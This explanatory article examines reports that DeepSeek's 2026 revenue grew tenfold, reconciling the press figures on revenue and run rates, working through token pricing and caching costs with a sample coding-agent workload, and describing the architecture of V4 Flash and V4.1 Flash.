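# DeepSeek's tenfold revenue growth in 2026 and the part played by V4 Flash

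## DeepSeek and how it earns money

In August 2026, The Information reported in *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had taken in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. Other outlets, including the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber in *DeepSeek'in geliri bir yılda 10 katına çıktı*, partly attributed the growth to V4 Flash, a small, cheap model that DeepSeek had offered since April.

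DeepSeek is a private company and publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't look up the tenfold figure. It comes from The Information, which relied on two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances. DeepSeek had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese portal 凤凰网 summarised the story in *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). Outsiders can still test the figure against DeepSeek's products and prices, which are public.

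Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. He had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research. According to Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, DeepSeek had no other backer until its first outside funding round in June 2026. 张 reported in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资* that even after that round, in September 2026, Liang told a meeting of investors that raising revenue was not a priority for now.

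Most people outside China first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Within a week its chatbot had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and on 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than a sixth of its market value. ThePrint attributed part of the shock to DeepSeek's claim that it had spent less than $6 million on the chips used for training, far less than its American rivals.

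### What DeepSeek sells and what it gives away

DeepSeek's chatbot, the product that made the company famous, earns no money. It is free on the web and on phones, carries no advertising and has no in-app purchases. DeepSeek still pays for the computing time each answer uses.

DeepSeek also gives away its models. It publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that lets anyone download and run them. A company with suitable hardware can therefore use a DeepSeek model without paying DeepSeek. V4 Flash does not need exotic hardware, since *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* mentions a compressed version that runs on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory. Other businesses, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, offer DeepSeek's models through their own services, and Sacra notes that some corporate buyers prefer such hosts because they do not want to send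 their data to DeepSeek. The popularity of a DeepSeek model is therefore only indirect evidence of DeepSeek's income.

DeepSeek earns almost all of its revenue from its API, according to 张. The API is a paid service through which developers' programs send requests to models running on DeepSeek's servers. Customers pay in advance, and DeepSeek deducts the cost of each request from their balance. The API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a developer can often switch an existing program to DeepSeek by changing a web address and the name of the model, and can presumably switch away about as easily.

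### What a token costs

DeepSeek bills by the token. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and DeepSeek's *Token 用量计算* gives a rule of thumb of 0.3 tokens per English character. A thousand characters of English thus come to about 300 tokens. The billing rule in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* is a single multiplication, the number of tokens times the price, but there are three prices:

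- Cached input is text that the service has already processed and stored. For V4 Flash, DeepSeek charged $0.0028 per million tokens until it raised its prices on 17 August 2026.
- New input is text that the service has not stored. It cost $0.14 per million tokens, fifty times as much.
- Output is the text that the model writes. It cost $0.28 per million tokens.

DeepSeek can charge less for cached input because it reuses earlier calculations. To process a request, a language model calculates a set of intermediate values for every token, and each token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests open with the same 50,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same both times. DeepSeek can keep them on disk and load them, which takes much less computation than calculating them again. When DeepSeek (2024) introduced this system, it cut the price of repeated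 input to a tenth of the price of new input. It also reported that, for a largely repeated request of 128,000 tokens, the wait for the first word of the answer fell from 13 seconds to half a second.

The match has to begin at the first token. DeepSeek's *Context Caching* gives the example of a conversation in which the second question is sent with the first question and answer, and everything before the new question counts as cached. *Context Has a Price* (2026) explains that if a program changes something near the top of its request, the full input price applies again to everything from that point on.

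Coding agents suit this price list very well. A coding agent is a program that uses a model to search through a software project, edit files and run tests, one step at a time. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent resends the whole session at every step, including the instructions, the files it has opened, the test results and the model's earlier replies. In a hypothetical session, the first request holds 50,000 tokens of instructions and code. After each request, the model replies with 700 tokens and the agent adds 1,000 tokens of new material, such as a test result, until the agent has made 40 requests.

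By then the agent has sent about 3.33 million input tokens. Of these, 89,000 were new (the opening 50,000, plus 1,000 for each of the 39 later requests). The other 3.24 million, or 97%, were repeats. The model wrote 28,000 tokens in all.

Thirty such sessions, rounded to whole millions, make 97 million cached input tokens, 3 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens. This mix will serve as the sample workload wherever a price needs a concrete job to apply to. At V4 Flash's prices before the August rise, it cost 97 cents:

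| | Tokens (millions) | Share of tokens | Price per million | Charge | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 97 | 96% | $0.0028 | $0.27 | 28% |
| New input | 3 | 3% | $0.14 | $0.42 | 43% |
| Output | 1 | 1% | $0.28 | $0.28 | 29% |
| Total | 101 | 100% | | $0.97 | 100% |

Nearly all the tokens on the bill are cached input, but they account for little more than a quarter of the cost. Without the cache, DeepSeek would have charged the new-input price for all 100 million input tokens, and the job would have cost $14.28. Two customers who each use 101 million tokens can therefore pay amounts that differ by a factor of almost fifteen, so token volume can't be converted into revenue without knowing the mix of cached input, new input and output.

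Measurements of other companies' models suggest that 97% cached input is realistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested coding agents on repairing software bugs and found that cached tokens made up 96% of the input for Anthropic's Claude Code. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), the share was 94.1% across six experimental runs, even though sessions averaged only 13 steps. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) examined one company's actual use of Claude Code and found that 99.3% of 15.31 billion input tokens were cached. The share was 86.4% during a period when the company ran a GLM model on its own machines. None of these agents ran on DeepSeek, and DeepSeek does not publish the mix for its own customers, so the sample workload is a plausible coding job and not an average of DeepSeek's traffic. The sample may also assume too much output, at one token for every 100 of input,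 since Claude Code in the company study produced about one for every 760.

The breakdown of spending varies more than the breakdown of tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) studied an agent on 500 programming problems and found that cached input was the largest item in dollars too, at every phase of the work, even though an output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a cached one. In the sample workload on V4 Flash, cached input was the smallest item in dollars. Its share depends largely on the seller's discount for repeated text, which was very large at DeepSeek before August.

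### Revenue, run rate, gross margin and net loss

Press coverage of DeepSeek mixes four financial measures, and a small invented company can show how they differ. The company opens an API on 1 January, and its monthly sales from January to July are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 million yuan.

Its revenue for the period is the sum of those sales, 10 million yuan.

Its run rate, also called annualized revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Multiplying July's 3 million by twelve gives 36 million, while multiplying the last three months' 7 million by four gives 28 million. Both methods are legitimate, but neither result is money the company has received, and for a fast-growing business both are far above the revenue on its books. The Information used this measure in September 2026, in *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*.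 Because the $1 billion is an annualized figure and the $70.7 million for January to July is a seven-month total, comparing them doesn't show that revenue grew fourteenfold in two months.

Now suppose that the company spent 4 million yuan on the servers that answered its customers' requests. Of its 10 million in revenue, 6 million is left after this direct cost, so its gross margin is 60%. It spent another 9 million on salaries, research and training its next model, leaving a net loss of 3 million. A company can therefore have a healthy gross margin and still make a net loss, if the money left after answering requests does not cover its other expenses.

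### Why fame brought in so little in 2025

Sacra estimates DeepSeek's 2025 revenue at about $7 million. That is very little for a company whose app had topped the American download charts. Sacra attributes this to DeepSeek giving the app away and charging low prices for its API.

In March 2025 DeepSeek showed how much this policy cost it by publishing figures for one day of traffic on R1 and on V3, its cheaper general model. If it had billed every token at R1's prices, it would have taken in $562,027 that day, or just over $200 million in a year. *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* (Capital Brief) quoted the company as saying that its real revenue was "substantially lower". *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Analytics Vidhya, 2025) listed the company's reasons: V3 cost much less than R1, people used the website and the app for free, and customers got a discount at night.

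If Sacra's estimate is right, DeepSeek collected about one thirtieth of that theoretical sum over the year. The comparison is rough, since a single day soon after R1's release may be a poor guide to the following autumn. Outsiders also can't tell whether free use or low prices caused more of the shortfall, because DeepSeek did not publish the split.

Low prices are the less satisfying of the two explanations, because DeepSeek's later models were even cheaper. R1 cost $0.14 per million tokens of cached input, $0.55 for new input and $2.19 for output. Until the price rise in August 2026, V4 Flash and the larger V4 Pro were cheaper than R1 on all three. The sample workload would have brought in $17.42 at R1's prices, compared with $0.97 at V4 Flash's, so V4 Flash needed about eighteen times as much coding work of this kind to earn the same amount.

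## Checking the tenfold figure

The tenfold figure compares seven months of 2026 with all twelve months of 2025, so it understates how fast DeepSeek's sales grew. It is also hard to reconcile with a much larger revenue figure that The Information had published six weeks earlier. Simple arithmetic corrects for the unequal periods, but whether the two figures are consistent depends on how sales moved from month to month, which DeepSeek has not published.

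### Where the number came from

The Information posted its story at 11:50 pm California time on 25 August 2026 (the afternoon of 26 August in China). The reporters, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu, attributed the revenue figure to two unnamed people "with knowledge of the company's financial data". That wording suggests they had seen accounts, or at least numbers taken from them. Readers can't tell whether the two work for DeepSeek, invest in it or advise on its fundraising. They also can't tell whether both saw the same document. If they did, the second source adds little to the first.

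DeepSeek was negotiating a second funding round at the time, so anyone with a stake in those talks had a reason to want good news published. But the same two people also disclosed a net loss larger than the revenue, which someone promoting the company would probably have withheld.

新浪财经's *DeepSeek前7月营收4.75亿元 较2025全年增长9倍* (2026), from the finance arm of the Chinese portal Sina, appeared eight minutes after the original, and 凤凰网 published a long summary within two hours. Both articles repeated The Information's figure without checking it, so the number of outlets that carried it doesn't show how well established it is.

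DeepSeek had by then kept quiet about its finances for months. In July, 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？* that the company had not responded to a long run of rumours about its first funding round. Outsiders got a firmer idea of its valuation only when three listed Chinese companies announced that they had bought small indirect stakes, and two of them gave both the size of the stake and the sum invested. The announcements did not help outsiders estimate revenue. A Chinese investor who had taken part in the funding talks told 刘 that he rated DeepSeek's abilities among the best in the world, but that his firm had decided not to invest. DeepSeek had disclosed too little for the firm to judge the investment, including how it planned to make money.

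### How the comparison changed in retelling

The Information reported that DeepSeek's revenue from January to July was "roughly tenfold its full-year 2025 revenue". 新浪财经 kept that meaning and explained that ten times as much is an increase of nine times.

Other reports were less precise. *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, by 张, describes the tenfold growth in its headline as "year on year", a phrase that normally compares the same months of two years. For that to be true, DeepSeek would have had to earn all of its 2025 revenue by the end of July. In the body of the article, 张 compares the total with full-year 2025 but writes that revenue grew by about ten times, which strictly means that it was about eleven times as large.

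The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard ran the headline *DeepSeeks first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, which a reader could easily take as a comparison with the same seven months of the previous year. DonanımHaber reported in its Turkish headline that revenue had risen tenfold in one year. These versions all make the growth look slower than it was.

### Seven months against twelve

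If 475 million yuan is ten times the revenue of 2025, then DeepSeek took in about 47.5 million yuan in 2025. Dividing each sum by the number of months gives a fair comparison:

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Months | Average per month (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 47.5 | 12 | 4.0 |
| January to July 2026 | 475 | 7 | 67.9 |

The monthly average rose about 17-fold, which is the reported multiple of 10 multiplied by 12/7. This result does not depend on the exact sums in yuan, but it does depend on the rounding in "roughly tenfold". If the true multiple was between 9.5 and 10.5, the monthly average rose between 16-fold and 18-fold.

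A year-on-year figure would need the revenue for January to July 2025, which DeepSeek has not published. If half of the 2025 revenue came in during those months, the year-on-year multiple is 20. If excitement over R1 that winter raised the share to three quarters, the multiple is about 13. The only hint is Sacra's estimate that DeepSeek's run rate had reached $12 million by the end of 2025. That is $1 million a month, against an average of about $0.6 million for the whole year. Sales were therefore probably rising during 2025, which means the year-on-year multiple is probably above 17, the figure that even monthly sales would give.

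Sacra's figure of about $7 million for 2025 may not be independent support for the tenfold claim. At the exchange rate that The Information used, 47.5 million yuan is $7.07 million, and Sacra presents its figure alongside the tenfold comparison. It may have divided $70.7 million by ten.

DeepSeek also started from a very small base of four million yuan, less than $600,000, which made a large multiple easier to reach. If the reported figures are right, its growth in 2026 was real, but its low revenue in 2025 explains the multiple as much as its later revenue does.

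### The July run rate

On 15 July, Beijing time, The Information reported that DeepSeek's annualized revenue had "recently" reached between $400 million and $500 million. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter and credited API sales. The American payments news site PYMNTS covered the report under the headline *DeepSeek Revenue Nears $500 Million as Chinese AI Startup Eyes IPO*, which left out the word "annualized". Someone who read only headlines would have seen revenue of nearly $500 million in July and $70 million in August.

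A run rate of $400 million to $500 million means sales of $33 million to $42 million a month. The seven-month total of $70.7 million averages $10.1 million a month, or $121 million a year. On a yearly basis, the July figure is therefore three to four times the August one.

Some gap is normal for a growing business. The small invented company used earlier had a July run rate about twice its annualized seven-month total. DeepSeek's gap is wider, and its total limits how long the run rate can have lasted. At $400 million a year, a company takes in about $1.1 million a day and needs 65 days to collect $70.7 million. At $500 million a year, it needs 52 days. Even if DeepSeek had sold nothing earlier in the year, it could not have been selling steadily at the $400 million rate since before 28 May, or at the $500 million rate since before 10 June.

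The limit gets tighter once the other months have some sales too. The next table takes whole months at the reported run rate and works out how much of the total is left for the rest:

| Assumed run rate | Months at that rate | Sales in those months | Left for the other months | Average per other month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | July | $33.3 million | $37.4 million | $6.2 million |
| $500 million | July | $41.7 million | $29.0 million | $4.8 million |
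| $400 million | June and July | $66.7 million | $4.0 million | $0.8 million |
| $500 million | June and July | $83.3 million | None; over the total by $12.6 million | Impossible |

The figures are fairly easy to reconcile if only July was that strong. But The Information published in the middle of July, when its sources could not have known July's full sales and the latest complete month was June. If the run rate was June's sales multiplied by twelve, June brought in at least $33 million, and July presumably brought in no less. January to May would then have averaged at most $0.8 million a month, which is below Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025. DeepSeek would have had to shrink slightly over the winter and spring and then increase its sales about fortyfold in a single month, which is barely credible. The July run rate therefore probably did not come from a full calendar month of recorded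 revenue.

A mix-up of currencies is not the explanation, even though the seven-month total in yuan also falls between 400 and 500 million. A run rate of 400 million to 500 million yuan would mean 33 million to 42 million yuan a month, about half the average for January to July. Sales would have had to be falling sharply by the summer, but every other report shows them rising.

### Three hypotheses

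Three explanations remain, all unconfirmed so far. Sales may have risen very steeply in June and July. Someone may have calculated the run rate from a few strong days or weeks. Or the run rate may have included customers' prepayments, which the seven-month total left out. More than one could be true.

If DeepSeek began January at Sacra's rate of $1 million a month and sales then grew at a constant percentage rate, sales after *t* months would run at e^(kt) million dollars a month, and the seven-month total would be (e^(7k) − 1)/k million dollars. For that total to reach $70.7 million, *k* would have to be about 0.518, which means growth of 68% a month.

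On that path, annualized sales would have been about $340 million on 15 July, passed $400 million around 24 July and ended the month at about $450 million. Steady growth therefore falls about 15% short of the reported range on the day of the report, a far smaller gap than the one between $121 million and $400 million. The result depends on the starting point, though. If sales began January at $2 million a month, growth could be slower, and annualized sales would have reached only about $280 million by 15 July.

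Sales may have been flat until April, when DeepSeek began offering V4 Flash, and then jumped. The table below compares steady growth with an invented path that has a late jump. Both add up to the reported total.

| Month of 2026 | Steady growth of 68% a month ($ million) | Late jump ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| February | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| March | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| April | 6.2 | 1.0 |
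| May | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| June | 17.5 | 22.0 |
| July | 29.4 | 37.7 |
| Total | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| July, annualized | 352 | 452 |

The late-jump column was constructed to fit the reported figures, so it is not evidence that sales took this course. It does show that both figures can be true without any accounting trick. But it assumes extraordinary growth in the spring, with sales rising sevenfold in May and tripling in June. Growth also has to slow in July, since another tripling would have pushed that month's total far too high. Sacra's estimates of a $450 million run rate in July and $500 million in August would fit such a slowdown. But $450 million is exactly the midpoint of The Information's range, so Sacra may not have had any independent data.

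The second hypothesis, that the figure is a run rate scaled up from a short period, requires less growth. No rule sets how many days of sales a company must use to calculate an annual rate. DeepSeek based its theoretical revenue of $200 million a year for R1 and V3 on a single day's traffic at the end of February 2025.

Annualizing a short period can overstate yearly revenue even when nobody chose the period to impress. Suppose that developers buy half as much on a weekend day as on a weekday. A weekday's sales are then 17% above the daily average for the week, and annualizing them overstates the yearly rate by the same 17%. On the steady-growth path, that would raise the mid-July figure from $340 million to about $397 million, almost exactly the bottom of the reported range. The size of the weekend drop is a guess, but the example shows that simply using a weekday could be enough to close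 the gap. A burst of demand from a few large customers could also close it.

The third hypothesis depends on DeepSeek's customers paying in advance. Under ordinary accounting, a company books a prepayment as revenue only when it delivers the service. If a customer deposits $1,000 in June and uses $300 of it by the end of July, DeepSeek has received $1,000 in cash and earned $300 in revenue. Sacra calls the seven-month total "recognized revenue", which means the amount earned. If the July report's figure were based on deposits instead, it would be higher.

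Prepayments could have widened the gap, but they probably did not create most of it. On the steady-growth path, customers used $17.5 million worth of service in June. If the $400 million run rate was based on June's deposits, they paid in $33.3 million that month and left almost $16 million of it unspent. They had little reason to deposit so far ahead. The balance is held as money rather than tokens, so a large deposit does not lock in a low price. Some large businesses may still deposit several months' budget at once, and deposits tend to run ahead of use when a service is growing fast.

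### What would settle the matter

Daily or monthly sales for June and July would answer the question directly, as would a statement of which period the July run rate came from. DeepSeek may eventually have to publish audited accounts, which would be nearly as good. According to 凤凰网, DeepSeek has hired several investment banks to prepare a stock market listing next year, and companies that sell shares to the public normally have to publish such accounts.

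Revenue for the first half of 2026 would be the most useful number in those accounts. If it is less than about 250 million yuan ($37 million), then July must have brought in more than $33 million, and DeepSeek was selling at a rate of at least $400 million a year that month. If first-half revenue was higher, July as a whole fell short of that rate, and the July report must then have been based on unusually strong days or on something other than recorded revenue. Both tests assume that the seven-month total is correct.

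The balance sheet would test the prepayment hypothesis, because it lists unspent customer deposits as a liability. Prepayment would be a serious explanation if those deposits totaled 100 million yuan or more at the end of June, but a total of a few million would rule it out.

For now, the simplest explanation for both figures is that revenue rose steeply and the run rate was based on the most recent weeks. The August total is compatible with the July run rate only if most of the seven months' revenue arrived in the last two, and nobody has published the monthly figures that would show it did, so 张 claimed too much in writing that the total confirmed the growth trend in the July report.

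### The billion-dollar run rate

On 24 September The Information reported that DeepSeek's run rate had hit $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. It attributed the increase to a recent price rise and the models' continued popularity. The origin of the number is clearer this time, because Liang gave it to investors himself at a meeting and two people with direct knowledge of the matter passed it on, although 张 notes that the meeting had strict confidentiality terms.

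A chief executive ought to know his company's sales, so this is a better source than the anonymous people behind the July figure. But he was also trying to close a funding round by the end of October, and a run rate is the most flattering honest measure a fast-growing company can offer. *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿* (江, 2026) relays the report at length but does not mention how many days or weeks of sales the figure is based on.

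As in August, the many articles that followed came from a single source. The News International's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek hits $1 billion annualized revenue run rate* (2026) and the Chinese data site 199IT's *The Information：DeepSeek年化收入10亿美元，增长一倍以上* (2026) both credited The Information. 张 used the word "annualized" at the start of his article, but by the end he had dropped it and wrote of DeepSeek's revenue passing $1 billion.

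DeepSeek had taken in far less than that. A run rate of $1 billion means about $83 million a month, which is more than DeepSeek's total revenue from January to July. If August sales matched Sacra's run rate of $500 million and sales from September to December held at the $1 billion rate, revenue for 2026 would be about $446 million. That would be less than half of the headline number, though still more than sixty times the revenue of 2025.

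The September figure also makes the July one somewhat easier to believe. If DeepSeek's sales had been running at only $121 million a year in July, they would have had to grow eightfold in about two months. From $400 million or $500 million, they only had to double or a little more, and the price rise could account for part of that. This support is limited because both run rates come from the same news outlet and could have been annualized in the same generous way.

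No newer revenue figure appears to have come out by early December 2026. On 20 November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* used company registration records to identify the backers of the second funding round. The records list shareholders and registered capital but not sales, and DeepSeek had still not disclosed how much it had raised.

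## What V4 Flash is and why it is cheap to run

V4 Flash is the smaller of two language models that DeepSeek released as previews on 24 April 2026. It has 284 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and uses about 13 billion of them to process each token. The larger model, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. Higher sales at V4 Flash's prices would earn DeepSeek little profit if the model were expensive to run, and DeepSeek designed much of it to keep that cost down.

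DeepSeek gives the sizes of the V4 models and of the older V3.2 in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and those of the successor, V4.1 Flash, in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026):

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
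| V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 8 billion for input, 16 billion for output |

V4 Flash and V4 Pro both accept a context (the text a model can take into account at once) of up to one million tokens, or about 3.3 million characters of English by DeepSeek's rule of thumb. The weights of V4 Flash are under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*.

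### Using a small part of the model for each token

V4 Flash has 43 layers, and every token passes through all of them. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then transforms each token separately. Nearly all the parameters are in the feed-forward parts.

In an ordinary model, each token uses the whole feed-forward part. V4 Flash has a mixture-of-experts design, which divides that part into many small networks called experts. Each layer has 257 of them. One processes every token. For the other 256, a small router calculates a score for each token, and only the six experts with the highest scores run. (The first three layers skip the scoring and assign experts by a fixed rule.)

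According to the published dimensions, each expert consists of three grids of 4,096 by 2,048 numbers, or about 25 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 43 layers, the experts hold about 278 billion of the model's 284 billion parameters. Each token uses only seven experts per layer, or about 7.6 billion parameters. Attention and the other shared components make up the rest of the 13 billion parameters used for each token.

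As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. V4 Flash therefore needs about 26 billion operations per token, compared with 74 billion for V3.2, not counting searching through a long context. If every token used all 284 billion of its parameters, the model would need 568 billion.

The design saves computation but not memory. Different tokens use different experts, so a server has to keep all the experts in memory. DeepSeek spreads them over many chips, and data then has to travel between chips in every layer. DeepSeek hides this delay by splitting the experts into small groups, so that the chips can calculate with one group while the data for the next is on its way. In DeepSeek's own tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made general inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong software that lacked this technique.

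### Compressing and skipping the context

The model stores a set of intermediate values for every token in the context in what is known as the KV cache. Ordinary attention compares each new token with the entries of all earlier tokens, so each new token takes more computation as the context grows.

V4 Flash alternates between layers of two attention methods that require less computation. Compressed Sparse Attention merges the values of every four tokens into one entry. A small indexer then scores these entries against the new token, and full attention uses only the 512 best matches. Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries. Compression loses detail in recent text too, so both methods also use the last 128 tokens uncompressed. The first two layers use only those recent tokens.

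Late in the hypothetical coding session described earlier, the context is around 100,000 tokens long. For one new token, a single layer then handles:

| Type of attention | Entries for the long context | Entries used, including 128 recent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Compressed Sparse | 25,000 | 640 |
| Heavily Compressed | 781 | 909 |

The figure of 640 entries leaves out the work of the indexer, which still has to score all 25,000 entries to find the best ones. Each score takes little compute because the indexer uses lists of 128 numbers, while full attention uses lists of 512. The indexer also does its arithmetic in a very compact number format. V3.2 already had an indexer and skipped most of its context, but it did not compress the entries first.

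Compression can lose details. When DeepSeek tested how well the V4 models find information in long texts, their accuracy held steady up to about 128,000 tokens and then visibly declined. At a million tokens, V4 Flash scored 78.7 on the retrieval test MRCR, V4 Pro scored 83.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9. The hypothetical coding session ends at about 116,000 tokens, just inside the range where accuracy held steady.

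### Moving less data

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step the chips have to fetch the active parameters from memory. Fetching them often takes longer than the arithmetic, so parameters that take up less memory make output cheaper.

DeepSeek stores V4 Flash's experts as 4-bit numbers and most of the other parameters as 8-bit numbers, according to the model card in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values, so each block of 32 parameters shares a scaling factor that stretches or shrinks the range. These sizes imply that V4 Flash needs roughly 150 gigabytes, compared with about 570 at the more traditional 16 bits. Rounding a finished model this coarsely could damage it, so DeepSeek applied the rounding during the last stage of training, which let the model adapt.

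For now, these 4-bit parameters reduce memory use and data transfer but do not speed up the arithmetic, because existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one at the same peak speed as two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future chips could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

Speculative decoding reduces how often the model's parameters must be fetched. A small add-on module predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass. If several are right, the model produces several tokens with one fetch. The official 31 July version of V4 Flash includes such a module, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The module probably explains why NVIDIA (2026) lists that version at 304 billion parameters instead of 284 billion.

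### The savings against V3.2

DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that, with a context of one million tokens, V4 Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation per token and 7% of its KV cache. V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation and 10% of the cache, even though it uses more parameters per token than V3.2. V4 Pro therefore shows the effect of the new attention most clearly.

The 10% figure is calculated from the design and applies to the longest context V4 Flash accepts, where efficient attention helps most. With a very short context, nearly all the computation comes from the active parameters, so V4 Flash would need about 35% of V3.2's computation (13 billion active parameters divided by 37 billion). A coding session of 50,000 to 116,000 tokens falls between these two figures.

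The memory saving should shrink less at ordinary context lengths, because both models' caches grow roughly in proportion to context length. DeepSeek puts V4.1 Flash's cache at 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4 Flash's, so V4 Flash needs about 3.6 kilobytes per token. If that is 7% of V3.2's requirement, V3.2 needs about 51 kilobytes per token. A server with 100 gigabytes of chip memory for the cache could then hold about 280 sessions of 100,000 tokens with V4 Flash, compared with about 20 with V3.2.

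Room for more sessions on a server lowers the cost of each one, because the server can fetch the parameters once and use them to generate the next token for many customers. The saving depends on how full DeepSeek keeps its servers, which operation counts don't measure.

### Reusing input between requests

V4 Flash's small KV cache makes it much more practical to keep cached input on disk. The compressed entries for a 100,000-token session take up about 360 megabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for V3.2.

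Every layer also has uncompressed entries for recent tokens, and storing these for the whole text would take about eight times as much space as the compressed entries. DeepSeek considered storing none of them and recalculating them when needed. But the recent entries in each layer depend on those in the layer below, so an exact recalculation has to go back 128 tokens for each of the 43 layers, or 5,504 tokens in all. The agent in the hypothetical coding session adds only 1,000 new tokens per step, so recalculation would have multiplied the input processing at each step by about six and a half.

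DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that this option was too expensive in production. For V4, it instead saved the recent entries only at the end of each prompt and the end of each reply. Even so, these entries took up nearly half of the cache's disk space.

This storage scheme explains the rule in DeepSeek's documentation that a request can reuse stored text only up to a point where the system has saved a complete unit. The system saves a unit at the end of each input and each output, at fixed intervals in long texts, and wherever it detects that several requests share an opening. If a customer sends a financial report with a question about profits, then the same report with a question about costs, the second request does not match because the stored unit includes the first question. The system then detects the shared opening and saves the report as a separate unit, which a third request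 with the same report can reuse.

A coding agent rarely runs into this problem. Each request normally repeats the previous request and reply in full before adding anything, so the repeated text matches a saved unit exactly. Coding agents also stop for minutes or hours while a person reviews their work. With typical use, V4's disks kept entries for more than 72 hours, so an agent could often resume the next morning without the user paying the full input price again, although DeepSeek does not guarantee a match.

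### From the preview to version 0731

Many customers were switched to V4 Flash automatically after its April release. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company pointed two older model names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner, to V4 Flash until 24 July, which moved programs that had been using V3.2 under those names. Some of V4 Flash's early use therefore came from existing V3.2 customers, so its total use overstates how many new customers it attracted.

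DeepSeek released the official version, V4 Flash 0731, on 31 July. Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) notes that it came slightly later than the mid-July target and without the official V4 Pro. V4 Pro followed on 13 August. Version 0731 has the same architecture and size as the preview. DeepSeek changed only the post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to carry out tasks.

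For the preview, DeepSeek post-trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then trained a single model to match the predictions of more than ten specialists on text that the single model had generated. DeepSeek has not said how it changed this process for 0731, only that the new version is much better at agent tasks.

Version 0731 came out on the last day of the seven months in which DeepSeek reportedly took in 475 million yuan, so almost none of that revenue can have come from it. Any contribution V4 Flash made to the growth must have come almost entirely from the weaker preview version.

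### V4.1 Flash

V4.1 Flash replaced V4 Flash on DeepSeek's API on 10 September. It accepts images as well as text, a feature DeepSeek had tried in an experimental version of V4 Flash in August. Requests that still use the V4 Flash names go to the new model. At the launch, DeepSeek announced that it would also redirect V4 Pro's customers from 14 September (DeepSeek, 2026), but it kept V4 Pro running after users objected.

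The new model has almost twice as many main parameters as V4 Flash, but it should need less computation for a typical coding job. DeepSeek split its 40 layers into two halves. Nearly all input tokens pass through only the first half, and the second half derives its long-context entries from the result. This uses 8 billion parameters per token. Output tokens pass through both halves and use 16 billion.

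The sample workload has 3 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens, ignoring cached input. V4 Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, which averages to 10 billion, about 23% fewer. This rough comparison leaves out attention and assumes that both models need the same number of tokens to finish the job.

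V4.1 Flash also has a smaller cache. In V4 Flash, 41 of the 43 layers keep their own entries for the long context. In V4.1 Flash, only four layers create such entries, in a 4-bit format, and most of the others reuse them. The cache takes up a quarter as much chip memory as V4 Flash's. It takes up an eighth as much disk space, because DeepSeek no longer stores the uncompressed recent entries on disk. Servers keep those entries in ordinary memory for a few minutes and rebuild them approximately from the last 128 tokens if they are gone.

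DeepSeek found that the approximation had a negligible effect on the quality of answers, but acknowledges that it could still cause errors in untested situations.

Another 196 billion parameters sit in lookup tables. The model uses sequences of two to four tokens to look up entries directly, so the tables add little computation and can stay in a server's ordinary memory. The 552 billion main parameters, however, need roughly twice as much memory as V4 Flash's, which probably makes the model less attractive to a small company that wants to run it on its own machines. In its launch notice, DeepSeek invites anyone planning a deployment on 2,000 graphics chips to get in touch.

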